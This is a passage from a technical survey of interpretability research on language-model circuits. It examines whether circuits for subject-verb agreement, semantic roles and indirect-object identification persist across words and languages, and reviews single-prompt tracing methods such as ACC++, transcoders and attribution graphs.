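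For word frequency in copying, the evidence strongly favours a single mechanism with many interchangeable sets of edges. Each circuit was found using only prompts from one frequency band, so its success on the other bands can't come from combining several mechanisms, as it could for a circuit found on a mixed dataset. The asymmetry in Pythia-1.4b is the main reason for doubt.

For sentence patterns, the evidence supports more than one circuit in some cases, with the letter prompts as the best example, but it does not yet show more than one algorithm. The IOI variants with repeated names suggest that a circuit may need only a few additional inputs, and a transfer score doesn't distinguish a circuit that is missing ten edges from one that implements the wrong algorithm.

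One could test this directly by adding edges from the letter circuit to the name circuit, most important first, and recording how quickly the name circuit's performance recovers. If a few input edges were enough, the two circuits would probably share a mechanism, but if recovery required most of the letter circuit, separate mechanisms would be more likely. The experiment would also need repeated discovery runs on each kind of prompt, as in the Pythia study, to measure how many edges it takes to repair the difference between two runs on the same data.

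## Subject-verb agreement across verbs, nouns and languages

English subject-verb agreement follows the same rule whichever noun is the subject and whatever words come between it and the verb. Agreement is therefore a good task for testing whether a circuit persists when the words change but the rule does not. Researchers have varied the subject, the verb, the words between them, the sentence structure and the language, often more than one at a time.

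### Sentence structure and language

Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, intervened on neurons in GPT-2 and other models across different sentence structures and measured how much this shifted the models' preference from one verb form to the other. They concluded that the models have two mechanisms for agreement, and that sentence structure determines which one they use. The models also used similar neurons for sentences with similar structures.

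This fits the two groups of agreement templates that Wu and colleagues later found in GPT-2 small. Only one group requires the model to carry the subject's number forward to the last token, so we should expect some difference in components even if the model represents number the same way in both.

In *On the Similarity of Circuits Across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) compared the subject-verb agreement circuits for English and Spanish in Google's Gemma 2B and found them very similar. Both relied mainly on one attention head, which wrote the subject's number into the residual stream at the last token, where a few neurons in the final MLP blocks read it.

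The number signal was a direction in the residual stream, and later components use a vector's position along it to determine whether the subject is singular or plural. To test this, the researchers used the direction they had found on English sentences to change the model's activations on Spanish ones. The predicted verb flipped between singular and plural.

Changing the language replaces every noun and verb at once, so this result is strong evidence for a shared number signal. It is weaker evidence that the edges after the head are shared, because the same signal could reach Spanish verbs through neurons that English verbs don't use.

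### Verb forms in GPT-2 small

*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) varied the verb form, the subject and the rest of the sentence. The project had one author and an 80-hour limit, and it covered only attention heads.

The simplest prompts consist of a name such as "Alice", after which GPT-2 small should prefer "walks" to "walk". Africa ranked the heads by how much the answer changed when each took its output from a prompt that called for the other form. A greedy search then went down the ranking and kept the heads that improved the circuit's accuracy, while resample ablation disabled all the heads outside it. For each harder setting, the search started from this base circuit and added more heads:

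| Setting | Example prompt (right form, wrong form) | Heads, out of 144 | Circuit accuracy | Full model's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | "Alice" (walks, walk) | 12 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Pronoun | "She" (walks, walk) | 22 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Plural | "Alice and Bob" (walk, walks) | 23 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Negation | "Alice does not" (walk, walks) | 29 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Past tense | "Alice" (walked, walk) | 55 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
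| Opening word | "Surprisingly, Alice" (walks, walked) | 82 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Irregular verb | "Alice" (eats, eat) | 97 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| All combined | – | 125 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Africa suggests that GPT-2 spreads its processing over more heads as the language gets more complex, but the numbers don't support this well. The plural and negation circuits barely work, scoring close to the 0.5 that guessing would give. The search for the negation circuit stopped at 29 heads, and a circuit that handles negation could be much larger. Africa is also sceptical of conclusions from the circuits that performed poorly.

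Several of the settings don't test agreement. The verb after "does not" is always "walk", and "walked" is the same for every subject. The opening-word example compares "walks" with "walked", which differ in tense. The irregular example doesn't test irregular agreement, because "eat" is irregular only in the past tense and forms "eats" just as "walk" forms "walks". The paper also reports two different accuracies for the full model on irregular verbs, 0.62 and 0.93.

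Five heads from the base circuit recur in every setting, but partly because each search started with the base circuit already in place. Ablating these heads sharply reduced performance, which is better evidence that they matter. Their function is unclear. Many of the later heads attend strongly to "Alice", which is both the subject and the first token, and Africa acknowledges that they may be attending to it simply because it comes first, which would make them attention sinks.

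### New subjects in the Pythia models

The agreement experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues is much better controlled. They varied the subject and the intervening noun but kept the verb the same. The intervening noun always has the opposite number from the subject, as in "The book on the tables", and the model must choose between "is" and "are".

The design follows their copying experiment, with words from different frequency bands and three ACDC runs per condition. The main comparison uses the low, medium and high bands, whose nouns they matched exactly for length. They used a band of very common nouns and a mixed control only for secondary checks. The rarest band contained no suitable noun pairs.

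| Model | Edges in circuit | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency | Own-band advantage in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70m | 30 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.018 |
| Pythia-160m | 99 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.002 |
| Pythia-410m | 133 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.019 |
| Pythia-1b | 151 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.008 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 386 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.011 |

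These circuits perform well for their size. On average they retained between 89.5% and 93.8% of the full model's accuracy, depending on the model, and the worst circuit retained 80.9%.

When the researchers ablated the circuit's edges and kept all the others, accuracy fell below 1%. Guessing between two verbs would give about 50%, so something pushed the model towards the wrong verb, possibly the values substituted on the ablated edges or the intervening noun, which has the wrong number. The rest of the model rarely corrected the error, which is good evidence that these edges control the choice of verb.

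Changing the band made little difference to which edges ACDC selected. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated runs on one band, and in Pythia-410m they overlapped slightly more. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone achieved 99.6–103.8% of the full circuits' accuracy on average. The edges common to all five did much worse, as they had in copying.

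The own-band advantage is small everywhere and statistically significant only in Pythia-410m. The researchers tested it by shuffling the three band labels within each of the three runs, which gives $6^3 = 216$ possible arrangements. In Pythia-410m, the real labels produced the largest advantage of all 216, the strongest result the test can give. After correction for testing five models, the p-value is $5/216$, or 0.023.

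This advantage disappears under zero and mean ablation. However, zero ablation leaves the circuits with accuracies of only 0.33 to 0.51, and a direct comparison finds no significant difference between the ablation methods. Bayat Makou and colleagues are therefore more cautious than they were about copying, and say they have not shown the advantage to be an artefact.

Two frequency effects from the copying task did not carry over to subject-verb agreement. Circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger. In four of the five models, the transfer asymmetry reversed, and circuits for common nouns did better on rarer nouns than circuits for rarer nouns did on common ones. The effects in copying probably do not come from a general difference in how the models handle rare words.

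This is good evidence that the agreement circuit persists across subjects, but it provides very little evidence that the circuit persists across verbs, because "is" and "are" are forms of a single, highly irregular verb. An edge that raises the logit of "are" might have no effect on the logit of "walk".

### A circuit of one head and 18 neurons

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, varied the verbs and nouns but not the language. They built a circuit for Pythia-1b from sentence openings such as "The guard near the doctors", scoring three pairs of verb forms: "is" and "are", "was" and "were", and "has" and "have". They chose the circuit's components partly by gradient-based scores and partly by hand.

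The circuit has three stages:

1. Ten MLP neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns. One in layer 5 averages 3.3 on plural nouns and about −0.1 on singular nouns and on words that aren't nouns.
2. Head 7 in layer 13 carries the number to the last token. One direction in its 256-dimensional output accounts for essentially all of its effect, much like the number direction in Gemma 2B.
3. Eight neurons at the last token adjust the verb logits. Three favour the right form, and five push against it.

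In the last stage, different neurons are active depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. One neuron in layer 14 averages 2.9 after plural subjects and about zero after singular ones, while another averages 1.7 after singular subjects and about zero after plural ones. A diagram of heads and MLP blocks would miss this difference because it would show the same edges for both kinds of sentence.

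Yao and colleagues tested the circuit by running the full model on one sentence while giving the circuit's components the activations they have when the subject's number is reversed. Let $G$ be the log of the probability of the original sentence's correct verb divided by the probability of the other form. Their measure of sufficiency is

$$\frac{G(\text{original}) - G(\text{circuit swapped})}{G(\text{original}) - G(\text{reversed subject})}$$

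On the original template, $G$ is 3.48 for the original sentence and −3.48 for its partner. Swapping the circuit's activations gives −2.30, so the sufficiency is 5.78/6.96, or 83%. The researchers then changed the sentences without looking for a new circuit:

| Change | Example | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | "The guard near the doctors" | 83% |
| 13 new subjects | "The nurse near the doctors" | 82% |
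| 36 new verb pairs | "runs" or "run" | 85% |
| Opening word | "Apparently, the guard near the doctors" | 81% |
| Longer phrase in between | "The guard near the respected senior doctors" | 88% |
| Relative clause ending in a noun | "The guard that liked the doctor" | 89% |
| Relative clause ending in a verb | "The guard that the doctor liked" | 80% |
| Nothing in between | "The guard" | 78% |
| Wikipedia text | "The origins of Imagism" | 82% |
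| Adverb before the verb | "The guard near the doctors often" | 42% |

The same few components therefore control agreement across a wide range of sentences, with the adverb "often" as the clear exception. The full model still scores the correct verb 3.70 higher after "often". It scores that verb slightly higher (by 0.56) even when the circuit carries the opposite grammatical number, so some of the number information must reach the output outside the circuit.

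Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the last token may work only when the verb comes straight after a noun phrase. The last word doesn't have to be a noun, because the circuit also works after "The guard that the doctor liked". Perhaps the neurons respond at the end of the whole subject phrase, and so not at an adverb that follows it. Or the layer-13 head may behave differently at an adverb. The researchers propose holding the earlier part of the circuit fixed and searching for other neurons that take over at the last token. Such neurons would be a good example of a context-activated pathway.

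Wu and colleagues' agreement circuits for sentences with and without words after the subject shared almost no edges. In Pythia-1b, by contrast, the same components matter for "The guard" alone and for the original template, though their signals are not fully interchangeable. Activations from the short sentences reached a sufficiency of only 59% in the original template, while swaps in the other direction reached 85%. The two studies used different models and, as with the IOI variants, testing a known circuit can show more continuity than searching for a new circuit for each prompt.

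The edges themselves were less stable over training. By step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1b already handled agreement well, but two heads in layer 15 carried most of the signal. By step 18,000, the layer-13 head carried more than they did, and many of the neurons that had fed the layer-15 heads now fed it. The leading head also changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in six of ten Pythia-410m runs. Good performance on agreement evidently does not determine which edges a model uses.

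### What the new verbs show

The test with 36 new verb pairs is the most direct evidence on whether the circuit persists across verbs. It is a demanding test because the circuit was found using forms of "be" and "have", the main English verbs with irregular agreement, while all the new verbs add "-s" or "-es". A circuit that worked by memorising the forms of "be" and "have" should have failed on them.

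However, the 85% is pooled across verbs. If 30 of the verbs had a sufficiency of 95% and the other six had 35%, the plain average would also be 85%. The researchers averaged the verbs' probabilities instead, so verbs to which the model assigns higher probability count for more, and a failure on an unlikely verb would barely change the figure.

The test also leaves the rest of the model running. If each verb had its own neurons after the layer-13 head, outside the circuit, those neurons would receive the reversed number from the head and help flip the verb, so the circuit would still score well. The result shows that the new verbs depend on the same number signal, but they may receive it through different final edges. Ablating everything except the circuit's edges would be a stricter test.

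### Verbs inside the prompt

In all of these experiments the model has to predict the verb, so the verb does not appear in the prompt. The model's activations on "The guard near the doctors" are the same whether the researcher compares "is" with "are" or "runs" with "run". The choice of verb can change how much an edge affects the score, but not whether the edge is active.

In work on semantic roles, the prompt includes the verb. A semantic role is the part something plays in an event, such as its destination or the tool used. In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) used pairs of prompts with the same verb but different prepositional phrases. For example, "The courier delivered the package to the" calls for a place like "office", while "The courier delivered the package with the" calls for something like "truck". They ran EAP-IG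 on eight roles in three Pythia models and a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters, keeping 200 edges per circuit.

In Pythia-1b, circuits for different roles had low overlap, and Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that each role largely has its own components. But the preposition and the expected answers change with the role, so the circuit for tools could partly be a circuit for the word "with". Rewording the prompts for two of the roles left faithfulness and sparsity largely unchanged, which is reassuring, but two circuits can be equally faithful and sparse without sharing many edges.

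They also call the circuits highly localised because 20 components account for about 90% of the attribution. This is weaker evidence of localisation than it sounds, since the circuits contain only 31 to 36 components.

The paper's comparison between models has a similar weakness. Pythia-1b and the Llama model shared 51% of their top components but only 14% of their top edges, which the paper interprets as evidence that models reuse components but wire them differently. The comparison appears to match components by layer and number, but the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 3 in one model has no particular relation to head 3 in another. Both models have 16 layers, so shared MLP blocks could account for much of the overlap.

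A component's function can also change with model size. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) ablated neurons associated with particular semantic roles in four very small models, the largest with 57 million transformer parameters. Ablating neurons associated with the agent, the one who performs the action, reduced performance in the smaller models but improved it in the larger ones.

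None of this tests whether the circuit for a role depends on the verb, because each role's circuit averages over many verbs. One could test this with the same kind of prompts by keeping the role fixed and finding separate circuits for "delivered" and "sent".

### A verb-by-verb test

Africa, Bayat Makou and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues did not rerun discovery separately for each verb. An experiment that did so would use the same template and subjects for every verb. For each verb, the researcher would score the prompts by the logit difference between that verb's two forms, extract a circuit several times on new samples, and run each circuit on every other verb with the edges outside the circuit ablated. KL divergence over all next tokens would not work as the score, because it doesn't depend on which verb the researcher is testing.

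We can work out in advance where differences could arise. Setting the final normalisation aside, the score for verb $v$ is $d_v \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final residual stream at the last token and $d_v$ is the difference between the vectors that produce the logits of the verb's two forms. If ablating edge $e$ changes $h$ by $\Delta h_e$, the score changes by

$$d_v \cdot \Delta h_e = \alpha_v\,(n \cdot \Delta h_e) + r_v \cdot \Delta h_e$$

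Here $n$ is a number direction that all verbs share, $\alpha_v$ is how strongly verb $v$ depends on it, and $r_v$ is the remainder of $d_v$. The change $\Delta h_e$ is the same for every verb. If $\alpha_v$ is positive, the first term ranks the edges the same way for every verb, so only the second term can produce verb-specific edges.

Suppose ablating one edge changes $h$ by −1 along $n$, and the second term adds −0.1 for "run" and +0.1 for "eat". With $\alpha_v = 1$ for both verbs, the effects are −1.1 and −0.9, so the edge belongs in both circuits. If another edge has no effect along $n$ but its second term is −1 for "run" and 0 for "eat", it belongs only in the circuit for "run". Edges that carry the subject's number to the last token should mostly be of the first kind. The second kind is more likely among edges that connect directly to the logits.

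Scoring also takes little compute this way, because a single ablation gives $\Delta h_e$, from which the researcher can compute the edge's effect on any number of verbs. Testing transfer between verbs would still require running each circuit separately.

A second version would put the verb in the prompt, for example "Yesterday the teachers walked. Today the guard near the doctors", where the model should favour "walks". The corrupted prompt would change only the number of "guard". The activations can then differ from verb to verb, so this version could detect edges that are active only for some verbs.

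In both versions, repeated runs on the same verb with new subjects would show how much circuits vary by chance. If the circuit for "walk" did as well on "eat" as the circuit for "eat" did, within that variation, the agreement circuit would persist across the two verbs. Failures might also group by verb class, with "be" and "have" separate from the rest. English has too few verbs with irregular agreement to test that properly. German would be better, because many of its verbs also change their stem vowel between singular and plural, as in "liest" and "lesen" ("reads" and "read").

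## Tracing which edges act on a single prompt

The agreement studies, like most circuit studies, score edges over many prompts. To explain one answer, a researcher needs to know which edges were active on the prompt that produced it. Tracing a single prompt can reveal an edge that acts too rarely to show up in an average. But with only one prompt, the researcher can't average out noise or tell whether the edge would act again.

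### Ordinary discovery on one prompt

The simplest approach is to run a method such as EAP-IG on a dataset of one prompt. Wu and Barez call the result a query circuit and found that the approach works poorly. With 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, circuits for single prompts from the indirect object identification (IOI) task recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while one circuit for the whole dataset recovered about 65%. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, EAP-IG needed about a quarter of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's edges to do better than random selection.

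Single prompts also make the normalised faithfulness score unstable. Wu and Barez replace it with

$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(\text{model, clean}) - L(\text{circuit, clean})}{L(\text{model, clean}) - L(\text{model, corrupted})}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

On one marketing question, the model scored −0.04 on the clean prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, and the circuit scored 0.10. The usual faithfulness score is 2.15, which would mean the circuit recovered more than twice the model's behaviour. The new score is 0, because the circuit's score differs from the model's clean score by 0.14, which is more than the 0.12 difference between the clean and corrupted scores. The new score always lies between 0 and 1, but it is 0 both for a circuit that greatly overshoots and for one that does nothing.

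A paraphrase sometimes yields a better circuit than the prompt itself, so Wu and Barez search over paraphrases and keep the circuit that works best on the original prompt. The resulting circuits, with about 5,000 edges (1.3% of the total), recovered about 60% of the model's behaviour on an average MMLU question.

So small circuits can account for much of the model's behaviour even on natural questions. But as with Edge Pruning, a search for faithful circuits may select edges the intact model doesn't rely on.

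### Tracing attention with ACC++

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called ACC++, which works from a single run of the model, without corrupted prompts or patching. ACC++ is narrower in scope, explaining why a given head attended to a given token. Earlier work such as *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) had traced parts of the IOI circuit through the features that heads use to communicate.

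Apart from a scaling factor, a head's attention score is the product of the residual streams at two tokens with a fixed matrix between them, $\Omega = W_Q W_K^\top$. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of directions:

$$x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream at the attending token and $x_j$ the stream at the token it attends to. Each pair $(u_k, v_k)$ works as a channel, which adds to the score when the two streams contain matching content. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels. The method then goes as follows:

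1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens where the head's attention is strong.
2. Split the residual stream at the attending token into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each direction $u_k$. Every combination of component and direction is a candidate signal. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small (counting from 0) has 118 earlier components, including the token embeddings, and so 7,552 candidates.
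4. Score each candidate by its contribution to the attention weight.
5. Remove the top-scoring candidates one after another, recomputing the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

A second pass does the same for the key side, using the directions $v_k$. It removes a component's contribution at every token the head could attend to, because the softmax normalizes the attention scores across all of those tokens.

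The scores come from integrated gradients, applied here to the softmax alone. If a candidate adds $c_m$ to the attention score of token $m$, its own score for attention to token $j$ is

$$\int_0^1 A_j(t)\Big(c_j - \sum_m A_m(t)\,c_m\Big)\,dt$$

where $A(t)$ are the attention weights after multiplying all the attention scores by $t$. The bracket compares what the candidate adds at token $j$ with what it adds at an average token. A candidate that adds 3 everywhere therefore scores zero, as it should, since the softmax ignores a change that is the same for every token.

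The threshold is $k$ divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to. Franco and colleagues use values of $k$ from 1.5 to 2.5, with 2.5 for their main IOI results. With $k$ = 2.5, the threshold at the end of "The book on the tables", which has five tokens, is 0.5. Suppose "book" has a score of 4, the sum of signals of 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and the other tokens have scores of 0. The weight on "book" starts at 0.93. Removing the largest signal lowers it to 0.53, and removing the next lowers it to 0.29, which is below the threshold, so the trace includes only those two signals.

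Removing signals cumulatively also finds some redundant edges that single ablations miss. If two heads each add 4 to the score of "book", removing either one leaves a weight of 0.93, but removing both leaves 0.2, so ACC++ selects both. ACC++ can't find a backup head that is dormant on this prompt, because a head that writes nothing supplies no candidates.

To build a circuit, the method starts from the components that directly affect the right answer's logit. It explains the attention of each head among them, then the attention of the heads that supplied those signals, and so on until none are left. The resulting circuits are much smaller than those of the earlier version, ACC, which replaced the softmax with a linear approximation:

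| Task | Model | Nodes | Edges | Edges with ACC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 85 | 154 | 639 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 76 | 147 | 354 |
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 87 | 215 | 7,086 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 45 | 81 | 594 |
| Greater-than | Pythia-160M | 43 | 88 | 177 |
| Gender of pronouns | GPT-2 small | 27 | 28 | 263 |
| Gender of pronouns | Pythia-160M | 33 | 52 | 132 |
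| Gender of pronouns | Gemma-2 2B | 8 | 7 | 806 |

These are averages over prompts. Most signals use a single channel.

ACC++ traces query and key edges, which helps explain where heads attend but is not enough to explain the output. For example, a trace can show why a head attended to "Mary" without showing how the information the head copied reached that token's position. The trace also stops at MLP blocks, so it records that a block supplied a signal but not what caused the block to supply it. Since MLP blocks can switch connections too, the trace may miss the original cause of a switch.

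Some evidence suggests that the signals affect the answer as well as attention. When Franco and colleagues ablated signals on IOI prompts, performance often changed considerably, while ablating random signals had much weaker effects. The ablations barely altered the residual stream (the cosine similarity before and after was close to 0.99), so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the change.

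### Automatic labels for signals

Franco and colleagues also used language models to label the signals from 100 IOI prompts. For each signal, they searched general text for the 40 token pairs where it was strongest and had a language model describe what the pairs had in common. A second language model then judged, for each of 20 of those pairs and 20 random ones, whether the description fitted. They counted a signal as interpretable if the second model matched the description to the strongest pairs significantly more often than to the random ones.

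By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The standard is fairly low, and the researchers say it is meant to distinguish signal from noise. With a typical description, the judge classified 70% of the examples correctly in GPT-2 small and 60% in Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing. At Gemma's median precision and recall, the judge would accept about 16 of the 20 real examples and 12 of the 20 random ones.

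The real examples were also among the 40 that the first model had used to write the description, so the test doesn't check whether the label fits new examples. Even an accurate label describes where the signal appears in general text, which may differ from what the signal does on the prompt being studied.

### Name order in GPT-2, wording in Pythia

To study how circuits vary, Franco and colleagues built 3,000 IOI prompts from two name orders and 15 wordings, and traced those each model answered correctly. They recorded each circuit as a set of edges together with the channel each edge used, so two circuits that use the same edge for different signals count as different. They grouped the circuits by Jaccard index.

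In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups, one for each name order, with no clear division by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that matched the wording. Gemma-2 2B showed neither pattern clearly, and some of its groups cut across both name order and wording. Wu and colleagues had already found clusters by template using edge scores, but here comparing circuits by edge gave clearer groups than comparing them by component, and comparing them by channel gave the clearest, so some of the variation is evidently in what an edge carries.

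Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, a Name Mover Head, is the best example. It appears in each group's most typical circuit and copies the right name in both. But the cosine similarity between the combined signals it receives in the two circuits is negative at the last token and near zero at the name tokens.

A head can attend to the same name in response to different signals because its attention score is the sum of contributions from its channels. Suppose one channel adds 4 to the correct name's score when the names appear in one order, and a different channel adds 4 when they appear in the other order. The attention weight is the same in both cases, and the head copies the name through the same value matrix.

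The traces suggest what the signals represent. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that the automatic label describes as marking the second item in a parallel pair. Another head writes a matching signal at "to". When the answer is the first name, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the labels are vaguer and mostly refer to parallel or repeated structure. Both circuits also use a signal for proper nouns.

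This could explain why, in Rai and colleagues' exact ablations, only the circuit found when the answer was the second name worked well on both orders. If the "second item" pathway adds to components that both orders share, a circuit that includes it could handle both orders, but a circuit without it would fail on one. This explanation is speculative and depends heavily on the labels. The strongest examples for the "second item" label come largely from code and formulas, such as the 2 in "arr2". The researchers used a stronger language model to write the labels for these case studies and skipped the scoring step.

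Part of the effect of wording in Pythia-160M has a simpler explanation. The researchers compared a prompt about two people "working at the store" with one about two people "commuting to the station", and mostly the same heads received matching signals in both. But the second prompt contains an extra "to", and one head appears an additional time in its circuit to mark the final "to" as the one that introduces the recipient. The trace therefore shows a context-dependent edge that the extra "to" probably triggers.

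Different heads can also carry nearly the same signal. In GPT-2 small, the signals that head 2 in layer 3 receives when the names appear in one order closely match those that head 7 in layer 4 receives when they appear in the other. A comparison of edges would count the change of heads as a difference.

### The same heads in four languages

Franco and colleagues traced 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Most of the same heads and MLP blocks appeared in all four languages, both in the multilingual model mGPT and in Gemma-2 2B, but the signals were partly specific to each language. Circuits in mGPT grouped first by name order and then by language, while those in Gemma grouped by language alone.

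More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The distance between circuits correlated with syntactic distance (0.83 in mGPT and 0.80 in Gemma) and with distance in the language family tree (0.88 and 0.84). These correlations rest on only six pairs of languages, three of which compare English with a Romance language, so they may mostly reflect the difference between English and the Romance languages. Related languages also share many words, and signals tied to particular words would produce the same pattern.

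The result fits a shared mechanism with some language-specific inputs, but the groups don't show whether the differences in signals matter. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested this for subject-verb agreement by using a direction for grammatical number, taken from English sentences, to flip the number of Spanish verbs. Swapping IOI signals between languages in a similar way would show whether the later heads can use either version.

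### Fixed weights and changing activations

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) traces what happens inside MLP blocks by approximating each block with a transcoder, a wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. These units, called features, are often easier to interpret than neurons. For example, one might respond to names of sports.

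If both features are at the same token, the direct contribution of an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$\underbrace{a_s}_{\text{depends on the prompt}} \times \underbrace{(d_s \cdot e_t)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

where $a_s$ is the earlier feature's activation, $d_s$ is the vector it writes and $e_t$ is the vector that the later feature reads with (setting normalisation aside). The fixed term shows that a connection exists, and the activation shows whether the prompt is using it. With a fixed term of 0.5, an activation of 3 contributes 1.5 and an activation of 0 contributes nothing. Even an edge in use may have no effect, because the later feature activates only if its total input passes a threshold.

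*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used transcoders to build attribution graphs, which map the features active on one prompt and their contributions to each other and to the output. Its cross-layer transcoders let a feature write to the outputs of several MLP layers. The paper applied the method to an 18-layer model and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Most edges between tokens have a third factor, the attention weight of the head that carries the information. An edge's contribution can nearly vanish when this weight is small, even if the source feature is just as active.

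Many of the connections in a model's fixed weights are never used, so reading circuits from the weights alone, without prompts, can mislead. Millions of features share the residual stream, and two of them can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. In the 18-layer model, a feature that promotes names of games had some of its largest weights with features for unrelated concepts.

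They reduce the problem by weighting each connection by how the two features behave on real text:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

The result is zero if the features are never active together. With this formula, the strongest connections of the games feature became much easier to interpret, but some connections with tiny weights also ranked near the top because their features often occur together. The formula also reintroduces an average over data, which can hide connections that are strong but rarely active.

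### Features that need context

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses the fixed weights for some kinds of features and the activity on particular prompts for others. Its first method, WeightLens, looks for tokens that activate a feature regardless of the surrounding text. It lists tokens whose embeddings have unusually large weights into the feature, adds tokens associated with strongly connected earlier features, then runs the model on each candidate and keeps only those that activate the feature.

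This check is necessary because strong weights did not always produce an active connection. If no token passes, the feature probably depends on context. Passing is weaker evidence of stability, because a feature that responds to a token alone might be inactive when the token is in a sentence. For features that don't depend on context, WeightLens produced descriptions at least as good as those from existing methods, without a dataset or another language model.

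CircuitLens samples 100 texts on which a feature is active and finds the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most to its activation in each. It groups texts with similar contributors, and a language model then describes each group using only the tokens that mattered. One feature can therefore have several descriptions, each for a different pathway that activates it.

This is close to what we need to study context-activated pathways, but the method first discards contributors that appear in too few of the texts, so it may miss rare edges.

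### Explaining attention in attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs with every attention pattern fixed at its values on the prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that this makes the direct effects between features exact but leaves out the features' effects on attention. If changing a word in the prompt makes a head attend elsewhere, the graph for the new prompt will show the new path but not what caused the head's attention to shift.

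*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. It also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph. To keep this manageable, it uses sparse autoencoder features of the residual stream instead of transcoders, so effects through MLP blocks are no longer linear.

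Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, information from "banana" reached the colour word, but different heads carried it. One set, which the researchers call concordance heads, attended to "banana" when the colour matched, while another set, the discordance heads, did so when it didn't. The interaction between the "yellow" and "banana" features raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads. The interaction between "red" and "banana" had the opposite effect.

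The researchers then changed the features that these heads read on the query side, adding "red" and reducing "yellow" in the original prompt. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No". This is strong evidence for a context-activated pathway because the researchers changed the proposed trigger and saw both the attention and the answer change.

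The same heads also seemed to distinguish a correct sum from an incorrect one when the researchers asked about 18 + 5 = 23 and then replaced the 5 with a 6. The pathway is therefore less likely to be specific to bananas, although two kinds of question are a small sample.

The method explains the score at one token but doesn't automatically show why competing tokens lost, whereas ACC++ does take competing tokens into account. Self-repair can also hide the effect of an intervention. When Haiku had to repeat the name "Sally" after "Aunt", stopping it required altering 3–10% of the heads. Altering fewer than half as many was enough when the attention of the other heads was frozen, probably because those heads would otherwise have compensated.

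More recent tools make attention itself easier to read:

- Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, now supports graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which sparse features replace attention as well as MLP blocks. For each attention feature, it lists the query and key features that most influence where it attends.
- *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* finds low-dimensional parts of the query-key space that correspond to recognisable features, such as the category a word belongs to.
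- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains models further so that their attention becomes sparse. Across ten attribution graphs, explaining 90% of the attention effects took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. The extra training changes the model, so this doesn't show that the original is equally simple.

### Errors in replacement models

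Transcoder graphs describe a replacement model, which doesn't always behave like the original. Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident.

A graph of one prompt includes error nodes, which add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. This makes the output match the original model's exactly by construction, so the match doesn't show that the two models work the same way. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) notes that paths through error nodes can't be inspected.

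A common measure of this problem is the replacement score, the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes only through readable nodes. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports a score of about 0.53 for its simplified graphs of two circuits that recall capital cities, so almost half of the influence passed through at least one unreadable node. Better transcoders raise the score, but the gain can be small. "Cross-Layer TopK" improved it by 0.04 over a standard design with the same number of active features.

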